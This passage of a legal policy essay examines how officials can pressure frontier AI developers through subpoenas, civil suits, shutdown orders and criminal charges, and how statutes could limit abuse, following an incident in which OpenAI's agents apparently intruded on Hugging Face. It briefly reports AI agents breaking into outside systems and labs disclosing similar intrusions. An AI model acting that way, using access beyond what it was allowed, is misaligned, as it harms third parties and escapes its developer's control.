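After the breach of Hugging Face, state officials pressed OpenAI hard without accusing it of a crime. In a letter of 3 August 2026 from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states told the company to preserve 11 categories of records and warned that courts could penalise it for losing them. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. The letter alleged possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy laws, but the states had not filed a case. If OpenAI had agreed to stop the tests, the states would have changed its research programme without going to court.

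Alabama went further on 20 August by subpoenaing OpenAI. The state Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it aimed to find out whether poor safeguards had violated Alabama's consumer-protection laws. The subpoena, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains 16 requests. One asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and another asks for all documents about those concerns.

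The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the request for names has no date limit and that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama consumers. The subpoena is about as intrusive as the one Florida's prosecutors prepared in their criminal investigation, which sought a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. Alabama may have a good reason to want the names, since people who raised concerns would make the best witnesses, and the 15 states had told OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers. But engineers may stop putting complaints in writing if they expect state officials to read them.

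Officials need very little evidence to issue such a demand. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may inspect a company's records even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", if it has legal authority and the request is reasonably specific and relevant. State courts generally apply similar tests. The Alabama subpoena lists no penalty for refusing, and an attorney general normally has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

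A company can sometimes get a civil demand blocked. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and one of the letter's signatories, used his state's deceptive-practices law in 2023 to demand records from Media Matters, a group that had reported on advertising beside extremist posts on X. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand because the demand was probably retaliation for the reporting. OpenAI would find it harder to argue retaliation, because the states were responding to a break-in.

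Party doesn't explain the pressure on OpenAI very well. Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that all 15 signatories were Republicans, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, and he served his own subpoena (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*) before suing OpenAI on 16 November. Months before the suit, 42 attorneys general jointly demanded records on OpenAI's business practices and its effect on users, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*.

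Bonta's suit calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and asks a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). OpenAI has a point, since Slabe notes that Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its own models and that Meta had made a similar disclosure. But OpenAI's agents attacked for days before the company realised they were its own, which is a good reason to sue it first.

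### Comparing the powers

Criminal charges are slow and hard to prove compared with most of the alternatives.

| Power | What officials must show | Time before it hurts | When a judge reviews it | Worst result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Probable cause to charge, then guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Often months or years, with heavy damage at indictment | Before any punishment | A conviction, fines and prison for its managers |
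| Civil penalty suit | Usually that a violation is more likely than not | Months or years, though a judge can issue a temporary order in days | Before any penalty | Large penalties and orders to change the business |
| Civil subpoena | That the request is relevant to a lawful investigation | Weeks | Only if somebody takes it to court | Legal bills and exposure of internal records |
| Licence refusal or shutdown order | Whatever the statute requires, which may be only a reasoned judgment about risk | Hours | Usually afterwards, and sometimes never | Its main product leaves the market |
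| Procurement ban | Often no violation of any law | Hours | Afterwards | Lost contracts and nervous customers |

The export letter that took Fable 5 offline belongs in the fourth row. Congress may soon add a stronger power of the same kind. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, the homeland security secretary could order a large developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with financial penalties of up to $20 million a day for violations (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). The bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI. At the maximum rate, the smallest of them would owe a year's revenue after

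$500 million ÷ $20 million per day = 25 days.

Few criminal fines come close to that, so removing criminal penalties would only slightly reduce what officials can do to a company.

Leaving criminal offences out of an AI safety law would make more difference to individuals than to companies, since nobody else can serve a person's prison sentence. Criminal investigators can also use tools that civil lawyers lack, such as search warrants and arrests. If the main worry is that an official will frighten one person into obedience, omitting the offence helps, provided that no older criminal law covers the same conduct.

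The argument for keeping some criminal penalties is that criminal procedure protects defendants better than civil procedure does. Prosecutors need a jury to convict, and the jury may not hold an executive's silence against them, as it may in federal civil cases and in civil cases in many states. Legislators who gave up criminal penalties might compensate with stronger civil and licensing powers, which lack these protections. A developer could then be worse off than under a narrow criminal law, even though no one at the company could go to prison.

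Officials can also use civil and criminal powers at once. When Florida sued OpenAI in June, the state Attorney General's Office noted that its criminal investigation was still going on. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use answers that a company officer had given in a parallel civil case, because he could have refused to answer and the government hadn't acted in bad faith. Companies themselves have no right to silence. If safeguards cover only the criminal case, prosecutors may be able to avoid them by using evidence from the civil one, so a careful statute would also limit what its civil investigators may demand.

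### Limits on what counts as a crime

Legislators could start with the default intent rule that critics of overcriminalization want. When a statute names no mental state, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness. Ohio is stricter, and since 2015 has treated most new crimes as void if they name no mental state. Such a rule keeps bad drafting from turning an honest mistake into a crime, and it has little downside because careful drafters will specify a mental state anyway. But a prosecutor could still choose which of several reckless developers to charge.

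Requiring wilfulness, so that defendants must know their conduct is illegal, protects more people but makes enforcement harder. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler with a debt to a Nevada casino, split his payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law punished only wilful violations and prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that splitting the payments was a crime. Congress removed the word "willfully" from that offence within the year. When the federal firearms agency, ATF, proposed a stricter wilfulness standard in May 2026, it acknowledged that the change could reduce enforcement (PolicyRisk (2026)). A wilfulness requirement would mostly protect junior staff and should be less of an obstacle in cases against frontier developers, because these companies employ lawyers to read AI laws and could rarely plead ignorance.

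Legislators can also limit a crime to breaches of narrow duties, such as filing reports and telling the truth in them. Of the three wordings compared earlier, the filing offence gave prosecutors the least discretion, though it punished the wrong developers. Product-safety law suggests that narrow duties can still cover serious misconduct. Two executives of Gree USA learned that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire but didn't tell the regulator for months. In 2023 a federal jury in Los Angeles acquitted them of fraud but convicted them of failing to report, and each received more than three years in prison.

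Even a filing duty needs careful wording, because the law has to specify when the deadline starts to run. KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. If a 72-hour deadline ran from the intrusion, OpenAI could have missed it without knowing it had anything to report. If the deadline runs from the moment a company finds out, a developer benefits from not looking. The usual compromise is to start the deadline when the company knew or should have known, but "should have known" gives prosecutors and defendants another phrase to dispute.

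A legislature that also wants to punish dangerous releases could add an offence with a reasonable-precautions defence, limited to cases of serious harm.

### Steps before a charge

Some laws require officials to try civil penalties first and allow prosecution only for repeated or concealed violations. This removes the threat of prison from ordinary paperwork disputes. Food and drug law works partly this way. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead or has an earlier conviction. However, a company may then see little reason to avoid a first violation. Until 2008, federal product-safety law let prosecutors charge only people who had already received a notice of noncompliance. Congress removed that condition after a wave of recalls of toys containing lead paint. If it had still applied, the Gree executives might have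 escaped conviction, because regulators cannot send a notice about a defect that the company is hiding. An AI law should therefore exempt concealment from any rule that requires a warning before prosecution.

Another option is to require a referral from a technical agency before prosecutors can act. An engineer at such an agency can tell a reckless test from an unlucky one better than most prosecutors can, and a written referral records who wanted the case and why. An AI statute would have to say explicitly that a charge without a referral is invalid, because courts might otherwise let prosecutors proceed without one. Dotterweich, the drug company president, argued on appeal that regulators had never given him the hearing that the statute in his case required them to offer before reporting a case to prosecutors. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could go ahead without it.

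The most obvious American agency to refer cases for prosecution is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Bullock describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would give CAISI $100 million a year, move it out of the department's standards institute and let it write rules on safety reports and audits. Bullock also doubts that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, takes AI safety very seriously. If Bullock is right, CAISI might not refer any cases while Lutnick oversees it.

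If an enforcement agency also writes the rules, and breaking them is a crime, its officials are defining crimes. The Supreme Court has allowed this since *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), a case about a shepherd who grazed sheep in a forest reserve without the permit that the agriculture secretary's rules required. Berry (2026) argues in *Congress Can’t Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* that the Court should stop allowing it. The objection has some force for AI, because an agency could make a popular product illegal by changing a numerical threshold. A legislature could let CAISI update reporting forms and thresholds enforced by civil penalties, while keeping the definition of any crime in the statute.

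Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a prosecution in England and Wales needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions or the Director of the Serious Fraud Office, and the Act as passed required the Director to make the decision personally. Earlier corruption laws had required consent from the Attorney General, who is a member of the government. Moving the decision to career prosecutors made it look less political, and one office sees every case, so it can treat similar companies alike. The consent requirement causes delay, however, and lets a single official block a good case.

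American law has a few similar rules. Under a 1968 civil-rights statute, for example, the attorney general or another senior official must certify in writing that a prosecution is in the public interest. The president appoints these officials, so the signature shows who is accountable for the decision but doesn't make it independent.

British prosecutors can be pressured too. In 2006 the director of the Serious Fraud Office ended an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Britain's highest court upheld that decision in 2008. A consent requirement can stop a bad charge, but it would not have prevented the director from ending the BAE investigation.

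### Rules for the officials who decide

Published charging criteria help companies predict what prosecutors will do and give outsiders a standard for judging prosecutors' decisions. English prosecutors follow a public code that requires them to consider whether the evidence makes conviction more likely than not and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The US Justice Department also publishes principles, but defendants can't enforce them in court. Published criteria also show companies how far they can go without being charged.

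Prosecutors should publish their reasons for declining to charge, because the biggest gap in studies of political bias is that nobody can see the cases prosecutors drop. Since 2016 the Justice Department has published some letters explaining why it declined to prosecute companies for foreign bribery. Publishing reasons can be unfair to a person or company that is criticised but has no trial in which to answer. In 2016, for example, James Comey announced that the FBI would not recommend charging Hillary Clinton but called her handling of classified emails "extremely careless". Agencies often remove names to avoid this problem, but that wouldn't work for frontier AI. There are only half a dozen developers, so if a letter described a loss of control of 700 agents, for example, readers could easily guess which one was responsible.

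An advance ruling lets a company ask whether a plan is legal before carrying it out. The Justice Department has such a procedure for foreign bribery law. It answers within 30 days of receiving the full facts, and a favourable answer creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful. Companies have obtained only a few dozen of these opinions since 1980, probably because asking means describing a doubtful plan to a prosecutor. Frontier developers might ask more often, since a release is worth much more to them than most deals. They would want assurance that officials would not later reverse a ruling, while officials would want to be able to withdraw one if the model did something the tests had missed. A deadline for answers is important because the procedure could otherwise become an unofficial licensing system in which disfavoured companies wait longest.

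Limits on White House contact with prosecutors are meant to keep presidents out of individual cases. Since the late 1970s, most administrations have had written policies that route such contacts through a few senior officials. These policies are only customs, so a president can ignore them or post demands to prosecutors on social media. Tax law has a firmer rule. Since 1998 it has been a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for the president or White House staff to ask the tax authorities to audit a particular taxpayer or drop an audit.

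Congress could copy that rule for AI cases, but the Supreme Court has made doing so legally risky. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court held that the president has exclusive authority over the Justice Department's investigations and prosecutions and may discuss them with its officials. A law that only required officials to log contacts would be more likely to survive a court challenge. The House passed one in 2021, but the Senate never did. Strict limits could also block legitimate contacts, since a president may need to warn prosecutors that a case would expose an intelligence source.

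An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, which is useful for AI because thresholds go out of date within a few years. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, a criminal law with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. As that example suggests, a deadline helps whichever side benefits when legislators do nothing, and developers could lobby for delay instead of persuading legislators that the law should end. An expiry date also does little to protect anyone already under investigation, because prosecutors can generally still charge conduct from before a federal law expired.

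Short time limits would probably make emergency civil orders harder to misuse. When a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A statute could apply the same limit to an order shutting down a model and make officials justify any extension in court. The government could still act within hours, but it couldn't use an open-ended order to bargain for unrelated concessions.

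### Executive Order 14294

The Trump administration has adopted several of these ideas for crimes that consist of breaking a federal regulation. Executive Order 14294, signed on 9 May 2025, says that criminal enforcement of such offences is "disfavored" and should focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. It also warns that the large number of regulatory crimes lends itself to "abuse and weaponization".

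The text in the Federal Register (2025) sets agencies these tasks:

- Within a year, publish a list of every regulatory crime they enforce, with its penalties and mental state, and update the list at least annually.
- In new rules that carry criminal penalties, state the mental state for each element of the offence.
- Send any new strict liability crime to the White House's regulatory office for review.
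- Find out whether they have authority to adopt a default mental state, and if so, plan for one.
- Publish guidance on when they will refer cases to prosecutors.

The guidance should cover the harm, the defendant's possible gain and expertise, and whether the defendant knew of the rule or knew in general terms that the conduct was unlawful. Expertise would count against every frontier developer, so prosecutors would have to use the other factors to distinguish between cases. The order strongly discourages prosecuting any offence that isn't on a list.

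Agencies have mostly published their lists of criminal regulatory offences. The Department of Justice (2026) listed 62 offences on 28 April and adopted the four referral factors as its general policy on prosecuting regulatory crimes. It told its staff to prioritise offences it had enforced, had threatened to enforce or intended to enforce. The health department, HHS (2026), listed 26 offences on 8 May. Two financial regulators, the CFPB and the OCC, issued lists the same day, and the CFPB's included dozens of offences (Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026)).

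These lists are far shorter than the usual estimates imply. R Street Institute's *New executive order offers promising solutions on regulatory overcriminalization* cites studies that put the total at 300,000 to 400,000 regulatory crimes. Much of the difference probably comes from how crimes are counted, since one entry on a list can cover many kinds of conduct. If the lists are complete, though, the government has told prosecutors to leave a huge number of obscure rules alone, which is what critics of overcriminalization had wanted.

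The order has changed the offences themselves much less. Seven of the health department's 26 offences are strict liability crimes under food and drug law, and three public-health offences don't specify a mental state. The department concluded that reforms "may be justified" and promised to evaluate alternatives. It can't do much by itself about the food and drug offences, because Congress wrote strict liability into the statute.

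The order has serious gaps as a safeguard for AI developers. It doesn't cover crimes that Congress defines itself, and it exempts national security and defence, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Trump Order Looks to Reduce Criminal Enforcement Carves Out National Security* (2025). The government would probably classify most frontier AI cases as national security or defence matters. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so an official who ignored it would face only the disapproval of the administration that appointed them. A later president can also revoke it, as President Biden did with its predecessor.

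### A late report under two laws

Suppose a developer's AI agents copy files from a supplier's server. The law gives the developer 72 hours from discovering this to tell the government. Its lawyers spend two days arguing about whether the incident meets the legal definition, and the company files its report 48 hours late. The company's chief executive has been criticising the president all month. In the spring, a rival on better terms with the White House filed a similar report four days late.

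A broad statute makes it a crime to "fail to act responsibly in connection with a serious AI incident", and the local US attorney, a political appointee, can bring charges without anyone else's approval. The next Tuesday, the US attorney announces an investigation. A grand jury demands the company's internal messages, including one in which an engineer calls the monitoring system embarrassing. The prosecutor can now also accuse the company of poor precautions, and offers a deferred prosecution agreement under which it would pay $50 million, accept an outside monitor and withdraw its agents from sale.

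If an indictment would cost the company $400 million in lost customers, as in the earlier example, and withdrawing the agents would cost $200 million, signing saves it at least

$400 million − ($50 million + $200 million) = $150 million,

even if it is sure to win at trial. The company can't prove that the rival got better treatment, because the rival's report is confidential.

Under a narrow statute, reporting an incident late is a civil violation with a fixed penalty of $250,000 a day. It becomes a crime only if someone knowingly conceals the incident or lies about it, or if the company reports late again within three years of a penalty. Before any prosecution, a technical agency must refer the case in writing and a named senior prosecutor must consent. The agency must also publish the length of every delay and the penalty it imposed.

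The agency asks for records of when the developer discovered the incident and why it filed late. It finds the lawyers' emails about the definition and no sign of concealment, so it imposes a penalty of 2 × $250,000 = $500,000. The US attorney cannot bring a charge, since the offence requires concealment, a lie or an earlier penalty. The published table should show a $1 million penalty for the rival. If it shows none, the developer can challenge its own penalty, because courts can overturn an agency decision that treats similar cases differently without explaining why. This is far easier to argue than selective prosecution, and the developer can use the government's published table as evidence.

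Now suppose the emails show that a company vice-president told staff to hold the report until a funding round had closed. The narrow law protects the company from charges that stretch its wording, but this is concealment, and prosecutors can charge it whatever the chief executive thinks of the country's president.

The design fails if the rival also hid its incident and the agency never refers the case, because prosecutors then can't charge the rival even if they want to. The developer will face trial for something its rival wasn't charged for, and its best remedy is a selective prosecution claim, which it will probably lose.

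### When officials ignore the rules

Each approval step works only if the person in charge of it is willing to refuse. Suppose a technical agency and a senior prosecutor decide independently, and each approves 90 per cent of well-founded cases and 20 per cent of unfounded ones. If a case needs both approvals, 81 per cent of well-founded cases and 4 per cent of unfounded ones would go ahead.

| | Well-founded cases that go ahead | Unfounded cases that go ahead |
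|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 100% | 100% |
| One approval | 90% | 20% |
| Two independent approvals | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% |
| Two approvals, both from officials who obey the president | Whatever the president wants | Whatever the president wants |

Requiring two independent approvals blocks nearly all unfounded cases, but it also blocks cases against 19 of every 100 guilty companies, some of which may have hurt people. Supporters of criminal penalties already think large companies escape too often, and given these numbers they could reasonably reject a third approval step.

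The bottom row could happen in the United States. A president who can dismiss both officials can replace them until someone agrees, as happened in eastern Virginia before the Comey indictment. Congress might try to protect the officials from dismissal, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of protection for the single heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021. Victims of a company friendly with the president would then be worse off than if the law had required no approval, because an honest prosecutor elsewhere in the government couldn't bring the case without a referral.

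A narrow definition of the crime is harder for officials to abuse than a requirement that they approve charges. An agency loyal to the government can refer a company that concealed nothing, and a loyal prosecutor can sign the charge, but the prosecutor would still have to prove concealment to a jury. A legislature that expects unscrupulous officials should therefore spend most of its effort on the wording of the offence, and rely on approvals mainly to restrain officials who are careless or overeager.

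However a law is worded, it can't make a captured agency pursue the president's friends. The main American remedy is state enforcement, because a president can't dismiss the attorney general of Alabama or California. Bullock warns that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would suspend state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years, though it exempts generally applicable laws. Consumer-protection cases like Alabama's would therefore probably survive, but the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, which impose narrower duties, might not. State enforcement also burdens developers, because a company that has satisfied one attorney general may still receive a subpoena from another.
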